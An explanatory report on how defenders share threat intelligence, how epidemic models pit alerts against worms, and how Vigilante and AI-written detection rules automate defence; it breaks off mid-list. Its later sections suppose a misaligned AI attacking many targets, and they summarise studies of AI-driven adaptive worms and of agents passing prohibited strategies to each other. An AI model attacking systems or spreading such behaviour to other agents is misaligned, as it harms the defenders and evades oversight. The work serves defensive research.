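# Threat-intelligence sharing as a way to pool detection across defenders

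## How one defender's discovery is meant to protect the others

Threat-intelligence sharing means that organisations defending computer systems exchange information about attackers. One organisation learns something from an attack, such as which internet addresses the intruder used or how the malicious file behaved, and passes it to others so that they can detect or block the same attacker. Companies, public bodies and security firms share this information through membership organisations, government feeds, commercial products and public notices of software flaws.

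Defenders share threat intelligence because each of them sees very little alone. Attackers reuse the same methods on many targets, but each victim sees only the attack on itself, as Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues point out in *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a study of how defenders produce and share threat intelligence. A hospital that receives one strange email cannot tell whether it is a one-off or one of several hundred.

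The most obvious benefit of pooling is warning. In their *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Johnson, Badger and colleagues use a phrase from the security specialist Tony Sager to explain that sharing allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". Pooling also lets analysts connect events that seem insignificant on their own. A failed login at one clinic and an odd web domain in the logs of another may belong to a single campaign. An organisation that closes a security hole after a warning also leaves the attacker fewer ways to spread, which gives some protection even to neighbours who ignored the warning.

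Much of what defenders share is either an indicator or a detection rule. An indicator is a single observable trace of an attack, such as an internet address, a web domain or the fingerprint of a malicious file. A detection rule is a machine-readable description of hostile behaviour that a security product can match against activity on a computer or network.

In a hypothetical attack, a clerk at a regional hospital opens an attachment that looks like a supplier's invoice. It installs a program that contacts a server the attackers control. Over the following days, the attackers steal an administrator's password, copy patient records and prepare to encrypt the hospital's files for ransom. They also plan to attack sixty other hospitals. For the first attack to help protect those hospitals, somebody has to notice the activity, recognise it as hostile, describe it in a form others can use and pass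 the description on, and the recipients have to apply it to their own systems. Each of these five steps takes time, and people still do much of the work.

### Noticing the attack and recognising it as hostile

The first step alone can take weeks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the Google-owned security firm's investigations during 2025, gives a median of 14 days between an intruder entering a network and anyone detecting it, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, the attacker told them 44% of the time, so the invented hospital might well learn of its intruder from the ransom note. These figures cover only intrusions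 that Mandiant investigated, so they leave out attacks that a victim's own software stopped in the first minute and attacks that nobody ever found.

The person who reads an alert also has to recognise its significance. The clerk's computer may well have raised one on the first day, a minor malware warning of the kind hospital staff see every week. Mandiant describes how one criminal group gains entry with unremarkable methods, such as malicious advertisements or fake browser updates, and then hands the access to a second group that does the damage. The median time between entry and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so an analyst who leaves the minor warning until the afternoon will by then be dealing with the second group.

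Intruders also use ordinary tools such as PowerShell, a standard Windows program for administrators. PowerShell appears in the logs of both healthy and compromised machines, yet automatic extractors sometimes list its fingerprint as a sign of attack. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations, and 13 named noisy logs as an obstacle to finding the events that matter.

### Describing it

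Once the hospital's analysts understand what they have found, they have to separate the attacker's traces from the hospital's own data. They describe the behaviour in a shared vocabulary, usually MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. They also remove anything that would identify patients, staff or the layout of the internal network. Vasan and colleagues found little automation at this stage. Of the 18 practitioners, 15 relied on scripts to parse data and 13 on manual analysis, while five used machine learning and three used language models. Seventeen said the risk of exposing private information was a difficulty. The sample is small, but such broad agreement across five employers suggests the worry is common.

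Language models could shorten this step. The same team gave three of them (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, whose weights are public) the activity logs of 45 malware samples. Two analysts had labelled 1,472 indicators in the logs. The models found 25% to 31% of these, and 51% to 78% of what they reported was correct. A crude rule that listed everything the malware had created or modified caught all 1,472, along with 2,115 harmless items that recipients might then have blocked. The models were better at removing private details, though there was a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. When the prompt prioritized privacy, no model missed more than 3 of 92 planted identifying details, but GPT-5.5 also deleted 50 values that identified nobody. It missed 10 of the planted details when the prompt prioritized usefulness.

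The loss of protection is probably smaller than the low recovery rate suggests, since many of the missed indicators were near-duplicates of one another. The models also read each log in a single pass, and Vasan and colleagues expect better results from systems that split the work into smaller tasks and check their own output. For now, an analyst has to review each stage.

### What an attacker can change cheaply

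A fast description is of little use if the attacker has already changed the thing it describes. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues set out this problem in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (2023), also known as RFC 9424, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force. They use a ranking that the security analyst David Bianco proposed in 2013, the "Pyramid of Pain", which orders indicators by how much trouble it costs an attacker to change them. Applied to the hospital, from cheapest to costliest, it looks like this:

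| Kind of indicator | In the hospital attack | What changing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | A number computed from the contents of the fake invoice | Recompiling the program or altering a trivial part of the file |
| Internet address | The server that the malware contacts | A new address range or hosting provider, and sometimes a change to the code |
| Domain name | A web address resembling the supplier's | Registering another plausible name |
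| Network and host artefacts | The rhythm at which the malware calls its server | Changing how the malware operates, which some attack tools make easy |
| Tools | The program that steals passwords | Finding or writing a replacement |
| Habits of behaviour | Fake invoice, then administrator's password, then records, then encryption | Planning a different kind of attack |

A fingerprint matches one exact file, so it rarely produces false positives (alerts that mark something harmless as hostile), but it stops matching if the file changes at all. Habits of behaviour last much longer, because an attacker has to rethink the whole operation to shed them. They are also harder for defenders to use. Finding a behavioural pattern takes skilled work, and false positives rise towards the bottom of the table because legitimate administrators do some of the same things as intruders. In January 2023, AlienVault,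 an open sharing community, held about 5.5 million file fingerprints of one common type, compared with some 27,000 malware families and 631 groups of attackers' habits.

Indicators that attackers can easily change can still be useful, because attackers often don't change them. Paine and colleagues report from their work protecting British public bodies that lists of addresses and domains disrupted intruders who used Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool, as long as someone kept the lists up to date. Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting arm, is less hopeful in *M-Trends 2026* (2026). He considers fixed indicators insufficient on their own, because attackers now change infrastructure so quickly and write so much custom malware, and he recommends detection based on behaviour.

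The pyramid is a practitioners' rule of thumb, and Paine and colleagues call for research into how cost, fragility and precision trade off. The pyramid also measures pain to human attackers, for whom a new tool means time, money and tedium. An AI system able to write a replacement tool in minutes would find the indicators in the middle rows of the table easy to change as well, and perhaps those in the last row. Mandiant has already seen malware that queries a language model while it runs, to evade detection.

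### Passing it on

Machines need a common format to exchange these descriptions. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a language for writing threat intelligence that both people and software can use. A STIX file contains entries for facts, such as a file or an address, entries for concepts, such as a campaign or a piece of malware, and the links between them. The hospital's file might link the invoice's fingerprint to the malware, and the malware to its server. OASIS, the standards body that maintains the format, published *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX)*, which lists automated defence in seconds instead of hours or days as one purpose of STIX. A companion protocol, TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), carries STIX files over the encrypted connections that websites use. Under OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021), producers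 host collections of data and recipients request them. The standard reserves names for "channels" that would push data to many recipients at once, but leaves the details to a later version. A warning can therefore stay on a server until each recipient's software next requests it.

One defender's discovery can reach the others within minutes, and longer delays come from people. Johnson and colleagues note that executives and lawyers may restrict what an organisation releases, and that sharing depends on trust, which takes effort to build. Sharers also limit how far their material may travel, commonly with the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels run from red (nobody outside the exchange) to clear (anyone). In the experience of Paine and colleagues, people censor themselves more in groups that are larger, more mixed in expertise and weaker in mutual trust. Joining all defenders into one network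 may therefore lead them to share less detailed reports.

Measured delays range from hours to years, depending on what is measured. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) compares VirusTotal, a service that pools suspicious files, with records from the devices of one security vendor's customers. New files reached the pool a median of 4.4 hours after they first appeared on a customer's device, but 11.9 million files that the vendor classed as malicious did not appear in the pool's feed during the study. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) followed six critical software flaws through 16 intelligence providers. The first addresses and domains tied to each flaw came out between 2 and 30 days after the flaw's public listing. In the slowest case, a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, the first batch held 44% of the 149 addresses that the providers eventually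 published, and 98% were out five days later. Six flaws are a small sample, and some of the delay may reflect attacks that had not yet begun. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) gives a median of 4.2 years between the creation of a public detection rule in the widely used YARA format and its adoption in mirror repositories. Defenders may have had the original rules sooner, but anyone who relies on the mirrors is working from old rules.

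The hospital has several routes by which to send its warning, and the other sixty have several by which to receive it:

- An ISAC (information sharing and analysis center) is a member body through which one sector exchanges threat intelligence. The idea goes back to a US presidential directive of May 1998, PDD-63, under which the Clinton Administration (1998) urged owners of critical infrastructure to create a private centre that would gather reports, remove sensitive details and pass them on, partly on the model of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.
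- Governments run feeds of their own. In the American one, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a government server pushes indicators to participants' machines, and most of them come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).
- Vulnerability disclosure deals with the flaw instead of the attacker. Whoever finds a weakness in a program tells its maker privately and publishes later, usually with a number from CVE, the public register of known flaws, so that users can install a fix.
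- Security vendors can turn a discovery at one customer into protection for all of them by updating the product that they all run. Passing it to outsiders is less common: a measurement that Vasan and colleagues cite found that 67% of vendors analyse threats but only 17% share intelligence.
- AI developers have begun to make agreements among themselves, notably through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats and about flaws in their models.

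### Applying it elsewhere

A warning protects nobody until the recipient acts on it. The second hospital's staff have to judge whether the information is correct, whether it concerns systems they run, and what would happen if they blocked something harmless, which could mean cutting off a laboratory. Johnson and colleagues add that a high volume of shared data can overwhelm an organisation without the staff and tools to process it. Smaller hospitals are likely to be in that position.

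Central control points avoid much of this work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a free filtering service for the system that translates web names into internet addresses. Once its operators add a malicious domain to the list, the block covers more than 925 public bodies, none of which has to update its own computers. Paine and colleagues report that the service blocked more than 160 million of 602 billion lookups in 2021. Among routine methods, this comes about as close as any to making many defenders act as one. But it works on domain names, which an attacker can replace fairly easily. Flubot, a piece of Android malware that the service blocked, could generate 25,000 candidate domains a month. Behavioural detection would outlast such changes, but it takes longer to put to use because it needs tuning and trained analysts at the receiving end.

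### The question for a misaligned AI

People built these arrangements against human criminals and spies. Suppose instead that a misaligned AI, a system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend, attacked many targets. Could the first victims' experience protect the rest in time? The relevant measure is alert latency, the time from the first observable hostile act to the moment when other defenders are protected against it, and every one of the five steps adds to it. The answer depends on four conditions, all of which have to hold:

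1. Defenders notice the first strikes, meaning the attacker's earliest hostile or unauthorised acts. Human criminals often announce themselves because they want to be paid. A misaligned AI with no ransom to collect would have no such reason.
2. The alert outruns the attack. A latency of two weeks may be good enough against a gang that works through its list one hospital at a time, and worthless against copies of a program that strike all sixty in an hour.
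3. The alert still fits the next attack. If the attacker rewrites its files, addresses and tools for every target, a prompt and accurate description of the first strike may match nothing at the second.
4. Enough defenders take part and act. Every organisation outside the network is a place where the attacker can strike without teaching anybody anything, and every member that receives warnings but leaves them unused remains as exposed as before.

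## Mathematical models of an alert racing an attack

Whether a warning can reach defenders before an attack does depends on how fast the attack spreads, how soon it hits someone able to recognise it, and how long everyone else then waits for protection. Researchers began quantifying this after 2001, when computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help) started spreading faster than anyone could respond. They used equations from the study of infectious disease. These worms could not change their methods, but they hit thousands of targets at machine speed, so they are a useful test of what happens when people have no time to react.

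### The equations

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the simplest version to Code Red, a worm that infected Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Each infected server tried random internet addresses. Infections grew exponentially while nearly every vulnerable server found this way was still uninfected, then levelled off once most of them already had the worm. The resulting S-shaped curve matched one organisation's traffic records reasonably well, assuming each infected server could at first find about 1.8 others per hour.

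That version has no defenders in it. Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, in *Vigilante*, add detectors, which recognise the attack when it reaches them, resist it and raise an alert. (In their prototype the alert carries proof of the vulnerability.) Suppose that S machines run the vulnerable program and that a fraction p of them are detectors. Let I be the number of infected machines, P the number of different susceptible machines that the worm has tried so far, and β the number that one infected machine can reach per second. Then:

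dP/dt = βI(1 − P/S)

dI/dt = βI(1 − p − I/S)

The term βI is the number of attempts per second by all infected machines. Multiplying βI by 1 − P/S, the share of machines the worm has not yet tried, gives the rate at which the worm reaches new machines. Multiplying βI by 1 − p − I/S gives the rate of new infections, because the worm can infect any machine except a detector or one that is already infected.

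Each new machine the worm tries has a chance p of being a detector. If one machine in a thousand is a detector, the worm tries about a thousand on average before it reaches one.

### The Slammer worm

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Many sites began filtering its traffic within an hour. The worm was close to ideal for filtering, since it was easy to recognise and used a channel that few critical services needed. The filters relieved congested networks but did not limit the number of infections, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Microsoft had released a patch months earlier, but the owners of those machines had not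 installed it.

Moore and colleagues estimate that each copy of the worm could at first infect about seven machines a minute, or 0.117 per second. With that rate as β, S = 75,000, p = 0.001 and ten machines infected at the start, the worm reaches its first detector after roughly 40 seconds, after trying to infect about 1,000 machines. If the alert protects everyone 2.5 seconds later, the worm will have infected about 1.8% of the vulnerable machines, compared with about 31% if the alert takes 30 seconds.

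As long as infections are a small share of the total, their number at the moment of protection is roughly

I ≈ (1/p) × e^(βL)

where L is the alert latency. (In this model a hostile act is observable only when it strikes a detector, so the clock starts there.) Losses rise in proportion to 1/p, so halving the number of detectors doubles the infections. But they rise exponentially with β times L, and at Slammer's speed each further 5.9 seconds of delay doubles them. Ten times as many detectors would buy the defenders only 20 seconds. If an alert waits five minutes for somebody to read it, no realistic number of detectors can make up for the delay.

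Now suppose that the attacker's reach doubles once a day and everything else stays the same. The first detector comes after about a week, and the tolerable delays stretch in proportion:

| Delay in doublings | At Slammer's pace | With daily doubling | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 seconds | 10 hours | 1.8% |
| 1 | 6 seconds | 1 day | 2.6% |
| 3 | 18 seconds | 3 days | 10% |
| 5 | 30 seconds | 5 days | 31% |
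| 10 | 59 seconds | 10 days | 93% |
| 14 | 83 seconds | 14 days | more than 99% |

Sharing at human speed is fast enough against this slower attacker if people pass on and apply the warning within a day or so. The median of 4.4 hours that new files took to reach VirusTotal would be fast enough, but the median of 14 days that Mandiant's clients took to notice an intruder would be far too slow.

These figures are averages, and how soon the worm reaches a detector varies by chance. In about one outbreak in twenty, it would try more than 3,000 machines before reaching one, and even the 2.5-second alert would come after it had infected 5% or more. The results are also sensitive to the worm's speed. Moore and colleagues give Slammer's doubling time as 8.5 seconds, but with a β of 0.117 it doubles every 5.9 seconds in these equations. Lowering β to match 8.5 seconds cuts the losses with a 30-second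 alert from 31% to about 13%.

The 2.5 seconds comes from simulations by Costa and colleagues, in which alerts took about that long to reach almost every vulnerable machine in a population of 500,000. The simulations included network congestion and let infected machines flood their neighbours with fake alerts. One detector per thousand susceptible machines still kept infections below 5% for Slammer, Code Red and a third worm, Blaster. Protection became weaker and more erratic when the worm spread eight times as fast as Slammer, when checking an alert took a full second, or when the attack began from 10,000 machines at once.

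### Getting the protection out

In the worked example, everyone receives protection at the same moment. Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, instead modeled alerts spreading through a network of dedicated servers, which filter the worm's traffic and pass patches to the machines around them. They found that the number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially in the ratio of the infection rate to the patch rate.

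In a simplified model where vulnerable machines install the patch at a steady rate μ, the share still exposed shrinks as e^(−μt). If the worm's initial growth rate is β, it multiplies by about e^(β/μ) before it runs out of targets. A β/μ of 2 multiplies the initial infections by about 7, a β/μ of 5 by about 150, and a β/μ of 10 by about 22,000, if there are that many machines to infect.

In Vojnovic and Ganesh's model, the patch rate needed to keep infections under a given limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of servers, so a much larger network needs only slightly faster patching. They consider automatic patching feasible if something keeps infected machines from scanning for targets too fast.

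Whether protected machines help to protect others makes a large difference. In *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, Shakkottai and Srikant compare a fixed set of patch servers with a network in which every patched machine passes the patch on, using the example of a worm like Code Red with 360,000 possible victims. With fixed servers, about 200,000 machines were infected after seven hours, even when each server could send out patches 300 times as fast as an infected machine spread the worm. When machines passed the patch to each other at only twice the worm's speed, infections peaked on the order of 1,000 and were gone in about five hours. This advantage disappears if the patch travels no faster than the worm. Shakkottai and Srikant also assume that a patch exists while infections are still few, which is unlikely when the attacker is using a flaw nobody knew about.

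Early warning also requires monitoring many machines. By their calculation, learning of such a worm within about 1.4 hours would require monitoring about 28,000 of the 360,000 machines, or one in thirteen. This agrees with the 1/p rule, since the worm has about thirteen copies by then.

### Faster worms and a "Center for Disease Control"

Staniford and colleagues expected a worm like Slammer before it appeared. They simulated what they called a Warhol worm, which began with a list of 10,000 likely targets and divided the search among its copies. It infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes. They estimated that a "flash worm", whose author had listed almost every target in advance, could finish in under 30 seconds. A prepared list removes the slow start during which a detector might otherwise give useful warning.

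They worried just as much about slow "contagion" worms, which would spread only along connections that machines make anyway and so create no unusual traffic to notice. They estimated from one university's traffic that such a worm could reach about 9 million users of the file-sharing program KaZaA within a month.

Staniford and colleagues proposed a cyber "Center for Disease Control", a comparison the Clinton Administration had used in 1998 for its information-sharing centre. It would identify outbreaks, analyse the worms and help fight them. Between outbreaks it would look for new routes of attack, develop detectors for them, and promote software that is harder to exploit. At the time, defenders identified worms mainly through a few email lists, which took hours at best. The researchers thought any communication between people would be too slow for the fastest worms, so they wanted a broad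 network of sensors and automatic agents that could block what the sensors found.

They did not settle who would control the agents or who would pay for the damage when an agent blocked the wrong thing. Openness was also a difficulty, because if the centre published its analysis during an outbreak, outside experts could help but the attacker could read it too.

Code Red gives a rough measure of how quickly owners repaired their systems without such a centre. When the worm became active again on 1 August 2001, each infected server found about 0.7 others per hour, down from 1.8 in the first outbreak. Staniford and colleagues infer that owners had repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems during the 11 days it was inactive. An attacker's reach would have grown about 2,000-fold in that time if it had doubled daily.

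### When the alarm is false

Automatic sharing spreads mistakes as quickly as warnings. In *Cooperative Response Strategies for Large Scale Attack Mitigation*, Nojiri, Rowe and Levitt simulated 729 organisations that each protected eight vulnerable machines and sent reports to a fixed number of "friends". Once the reports an organisation had received passed a threshold, it began blocking the attack and warning its own friends. Nearly half of the machines were infected when each organisation had 8 friends, compared with under 20% when each had 16.

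They then had 5% of the members report a worm that did not exist. At a threshold of 5, nearly 75% of all members started blocking. At a threshold of 10, almost none did, but a threshold that high leaves more sites exposed to a real worm. Blocking has drawbacks even when the alarm is true. In one run, the worm reached its greatest extent after 15 time steps, but members went on blocking for nearly 90. An alert that each recipient can check, like Vigilante's, would avoid much of the trade-off between resisting false reports and stopping real worms.

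Nojiri and colleagues expected their friend network to do badly against flash worms and thought central control would probably work better against them. Slow worms defeated the network because members that had seen nothing for a while stopped blocking, which let the worm keep spreading.

In their equations, a defence does better when it spreads the same way as the attack. They call such a defence a "white worm", though theirs carries only messages between organisations that have agreed to cooperate. Weaver and Ellis, in *white worms don't work*, reject the more aggressive proposal to release a real worm that patches the machines it reaches.

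### Models of AI attackers

The worms of 2001 and 2003 each used a fixed set of methods. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a new attack for each target, so fixing one flaw does not stop it. In 15 runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines in seven days, equivalent to doubling about every day and a half. Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, so the exponential formula fits it badly.

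At that pace, warnings shared within hours would arrive in time, if they still applied to the next target. But it is hard to know how closely the pace would match that on real networks. The worm ran on a small open-weight model from 2025, and only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, so a worm using a stronger model would probably spread faster. On the other hand, every machine had a planted weakness and none ran defensive software.

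AI agents can also pass on bad behaviour without breaking into anything. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, model an agent that takes up a prohibited strategy and transmits it to others through messages or shared files. Unlike a machine in the Slammer model, an affected agent can recover, either by correcting itself or because somebody isolates or resets it. In the simplest case the average number of further agents that each one affects is

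R₀ = d × q

where d is the number of agents it contacts before it recovers and q is the chance that a contacted agent adopts the strategy. If R₀ is below 1, the outbreak dies out. If it is above 1, a single deviation can spread to much of the population. A good alert could help on both counts, by getting affected agents isolated sooner and by making the others harder to persuade.

Wu and colleagues measured a quantity close to q by giving models the record of a half-finished prohibited task and telling them to continue. In the main test, the models took the prohibited action in 40% to 95% of 20 scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. If agents were that susceptible in practice, three contacts each would be enough to sustain an outbreak. However, the unsafe records were artificial, and Wu and colleagues have not measured contact or recovery rates. They warn against estimating R₀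 from such a test.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) observed an attack spreading from agent to agent over as many as five steps. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials. At that rate, an agent in contact with five others would infect about three. The software's isolation setting stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations they examined had the critical controls switched on.

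All of these outbreaks began with a person's deliberate act. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms that people release from agents that replicate on their own initiative, which face additional barriers and may not yet have a lasting motive to replicate. No one has measured β for a misaligned AI, and the formula is most useful for calculating how much delay defenders could tolerate at a given speed.

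### Where the assumptions fail

The Slammer calculation assumes that the attacker picks targets at random, that detectors never miss, and that one alert stops everything the attacker can do.

A large attack is guaranteed to run into a detector soon if it picks its targets at random. But a careful attacker may choose only a few victims or learn to recognise the detectors, which is why Staniford and colleagues wanted sensors that were either secret or too varied to avoid. If one hospital in a thousand could recognise the attack, the chance that at least one of the sixty in the earlier example would do so is about 6%. Raising that chance to 95% would require one hospital in twenty to be a detector. The model is also of little use against an attacker that waits for a good moment or strikes everywhere at once.

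The model can easily include missed attacks if detectors miss them independently. Detectors that each recognise a quarter of attacks are then equivalent to a quarter as many perfect ones, and the losses with a 2.5-second alert rise from 1.8% to about 7%. Shared blind spots are much worse, because if every detector runs the same product and the attack evades it, p is zero however many detectors there are.

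The assumption of a single method is probably the least safe for a capable AI. Even Nimda, a worm of September 2001, had at least five ways of spreading. The following illustration comes from none of the studies above. Suppose an attacker has several independent methods, each of which works on every vulnerable machine. It uses one until an alert blocks it and then switches to the next, which the detectors have to learn from scratch. Alerts prevent new infections but do not clean infected machines. With one detector per thousand machines and the other numbers as before, the final losses are:

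| Methods held | Slammer's pace, 2.5-second alerts | Daily doubling, one-day alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% |
| 5 | 15% | 47% |
| 10 | 51% | 97% |

While infections are few, an attacker using m methods in turn captures about (1/p)(g + g² + … + g^m) machines, where g = e^(βL). Losses compound because each new method starts from all the machines already captured and spreads for another full alert latency. A delay that is harmless when the attacker has one method can therefore be ruinous if the attacker has ten.

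The result depends heavily on what defenders do between alerts. If they cleaned the infected machines each time, every method would start from only a handful of infections, and losses would add up instead of compounding. An attacker that used all ten methods at once would also do less damage, since it would expose them all early. The most useful alert for defenders would describe something the ten methods have in common, such as what the attacker does once inside, because it could reduce the losses to those in the top row of the table. It would be harder to write and use, though, like other descriptions of behaviour.

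## Prototypes that detect and share attacks automatically

According to the calculations for Slammer, defenders have a few seconds to detect the worm, warn everyone and put protection in place. Costa and colleagues built Vigilante, described in papers from 2005 and 2008, to show that ordinary computers could do all of this without human help. It worked in the laboratory, for one family of attacks. Recent prototypes use AI for tasks that Vigilante did not attempt, such as turning a written report into a detection rule or repairing the flawed program.

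### How a Vigilante detector raises an alert

A worm like Slammer infects a computer by making a program mishandle data from the network. Slammer sent SQL Server a message too long for the space set aside for it. The excess overwrote a return address, the entry in memory that records where the processor should continue after its current task. The processor then jumped to an address the worm had supplied and ran the worm's code.

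A Vigilante detector runs the vulnerable program with extra instructions that follow such data around:

1. It marks every byte that arrives from the network as "dirty".
2. Whenever the program copies a dirty byte, the detector marks the copy as dirty too. A location becomes clean again when the program copies clean data over it.
3. It stops the program just before the program runs dirty data as code, jumps to an address taken from dirty data, or passes dirty data to a sensitive function, such as the one that starts other programs.
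4. It finds the message responsible and puts it into a self-certifying alert, which carries proof of the vulnerability.

This procedure doesn't depend on a particular flaw, so it can catch attacks that exploit previously unknown ones. It also stops the program before the worm's first instruction runs, so the worm can't detect the monitoring and suppress its attack. In tests it caught Slammer, Code Red and Blaster, as well as all 18 attacks in a standard set, of which the best earlier tools had caught half.

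### Why recipients can act on a stranger's alert

The alert for Slammer was 457 bytes long. It contained the name and version of the vulnerable program, the type of attack, the attack message, and the position in that message of the address the processor would jump to.

Each recipient tests the alert on a copy of its own software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. It replaces the attacker's address in the message with the address of a harmless function called Verified, then sends the message to the copy. If Verified runs, an attacker could have made the program run anything, so the recipient accepts the alert. If Verified does not run within a time limit, the recipient discards the alert. The check took 10 to 75 milliseconds for the three worms.

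A false alert cannot make Verified run on a program that is not vulnerable, so recipients don't need to trust the sender. A Vigilante recipient can therefore act on the first alert, whereas members of the friend network that Nojiri and colleagues simulated had to wait for several reports. The alert also contains little besides the attacker's own message, so an organisation would have less private information to remove before sharing it.

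Participants must still trust a central authority to issue identities, so that an attacker cannot join under thousands of names and flood the others with fake alerts. Each machine also limits how many alerts it checks from each neighbour and forwards only those it has verified.

A more awkward problem is that every alert shows how to carry out a working attack. Costa and colleagues cite an analysis of this risk and consider the risk limited, because a new worm built from an alert would have to compete with one that is already spreading. That is reasonable for Slammer, but if an attacker has used an unknown flaw only once, broadcasting the alert would reveal the flaw to everyone on the network.

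Once a recipient has verified an alert, it suspends the vulnerable program and builds a filter by replaying the attack and recording each test that the program applies to the message before it is hijacked. For Slammer, the resulting filter blocked any message that started with a byte of 4 and had no zero bytes from there up to the point where it would overwrite the return address. Even a version of the worm with entirely rewritten code could not get past this filter, because the attack fails without those features. The filter for Code Red was weaker, and an attacker could have evaded it by inserting certain characters.

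This makes Vigilante's alerts much harder to evade than a file fingerprint, as long as the attacker keeps using the same flaw.

### Speed and cost

Costa and colleagues timed alerts across a chain of five machines (a detector, three relays and a vulnerable host). The vulnerable host had a verified alert 79 milliseconds after Slammer reached the detector, 305 milliseconds after Blaster did and 3,044 milliseconds after Code Red did. The filter was not yet in place, but the host could already suspend the program. Most of the delay for Code Red came from generating the alert, since the detector had far more instructions to follow.

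The simulations described earlier, in which Vigilante contained all three worms, used these measurements. They also assumed 1,000 dedicated relay machines that the worm could not infect.

The programs instrumented to detect attacks took 38 to 51 times as long to respond to requests, which is too slow for a hospital's patient database. Costa and colleagues therefore suggest that a machine that doesn't need a database could run an instrumented one as a decoy, although an attacker who chooses targets carefully may never touch it. The filters used at most about 2% of processor time, so every machine could run them, even though few could run the detection.

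*Can we contain Internet worms?*, an earlier paper by Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, gives another reason for spreading detection across many ordinary machines. During an outbreak, an attacker could knock offline the central services that antivirus companies use to send out updates, whereas a network in which any machine can raise an alert has no such obvious target.

### Attacks that leave no proof

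A self-certifying alert shows that outsiders can make a program do something its makers never intended. An intruder with a stolen password doesn't need to do this, because the program is meant to admit anyone who supplies the right password. Replaying the login in a virtual machine would show only that the password works. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their detector cannot tell such a login from a legitimate one, and the same goes for backdoors that a developer has left in a program.

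Deception has a similar effect. In the hypothetical hospital attack, the clerk opened the false invoice, so the computer ran the attackers' program on an authorised user's instructions. The attackers then used an administrator's real password. Neither step has to involve a software flaw, so Vigilante could have missed both.

Whether such an act is hostile depends on facts outside the machine, such as whether the administrator was at work that night. One hospital can tell another what it saw and why it found it suspicious, but the recipient has to decide whether to believe it. Misaligned AI agents might well also use passwords and permissions that somebody gave them, in which case defenders would have to rely on descriptions of behaviour.

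### Detection rules written by AI

Language models can now write many of these descriptions. In *From Threat Intelligence to Detection*, Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues (2026) present AutoSigma, which turns written threat reports into rules in Sigma, a format that many security products can use. They cite an earlier finding that public Sigma rules covered only 60 of 193 catalogued attack patterns, so a report will often describe behaviour that no public rule covers.

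AutoSigma turns reports of attacks into detection rules. It fills gaps in a report from public databases, splits the attack into steps and finds the closest existing rule for each step. One language model adapts that rule, and another criticises the draft until it is acceptable. The test data included 20 blog posts about attacks on cloud services, for which experts had already written rules. AutoSigma reproduced the logic of 83% of the experts' rules, compared with 74% for an earlier system. On five reports about the hacking group APT41, its rules included about 95% of the indicators, while GPT-4o alone captured 18%.

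When AutoSigma used a commercial model, every rule it wrote was valid, meaning that software could convert the rule into a working search. With a small model run locally, 78% of the rules for the blog posts were valid, which would be a drawback for an organisation that cannot send sensitive reports to an outside company. AutoSigma also wrote an average of 12 rules per post that matched none of the experts' rules. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues count these as extra coverage, but the rules might equally add to the false positives. Comparing them with the experts' rules does not show how often they would match harmless activity.

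*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. The Microsoft researchers carried out attacks on isolated systems and recorded one to three days of logs, including harmless background activity. They then gave 16 model configurations 50 tasks. In each task, the model had to write a rule to find a particular attack in those logs. Scores from 0 to 1 depended mostly on the finished rule, which lost points for missed events and false matches, and partly on whether the model took sensible steps along the way.

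Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.637. The average across all models was 0.585 for attacks on Linux machines but only 0.282 for attacks on cloud services, which involved several steps and left evidence scattered across different logs. There were only eight cloud tasks, and models released since would probably do better, but these tasks most closely resemble what a careful intruder would do.

When Chakraborty and colleagues took full threat reports and related tools away from five leading models in this experiment, the quality of the rules the models wrote fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 on the same scale. The task already described the behaviour to look for, so a short, accurate description may give a recipient most of what it needs, which would make sharing quicker.

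Amazon already uses AI-written rules in its operations. Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *RuleForge*, describe a system that writes rules to recognise web requests exploiting published software flaws. In 2025 the US vulnerability database listed more than 15 times as many high-severity flaws as Amazon's team could have covered by hand. RuleForge produces five candidate rules for each flaw, revises each up to five times and puts them through four checks:

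- The rule has to classify at least eight of ten invented requests correctly.
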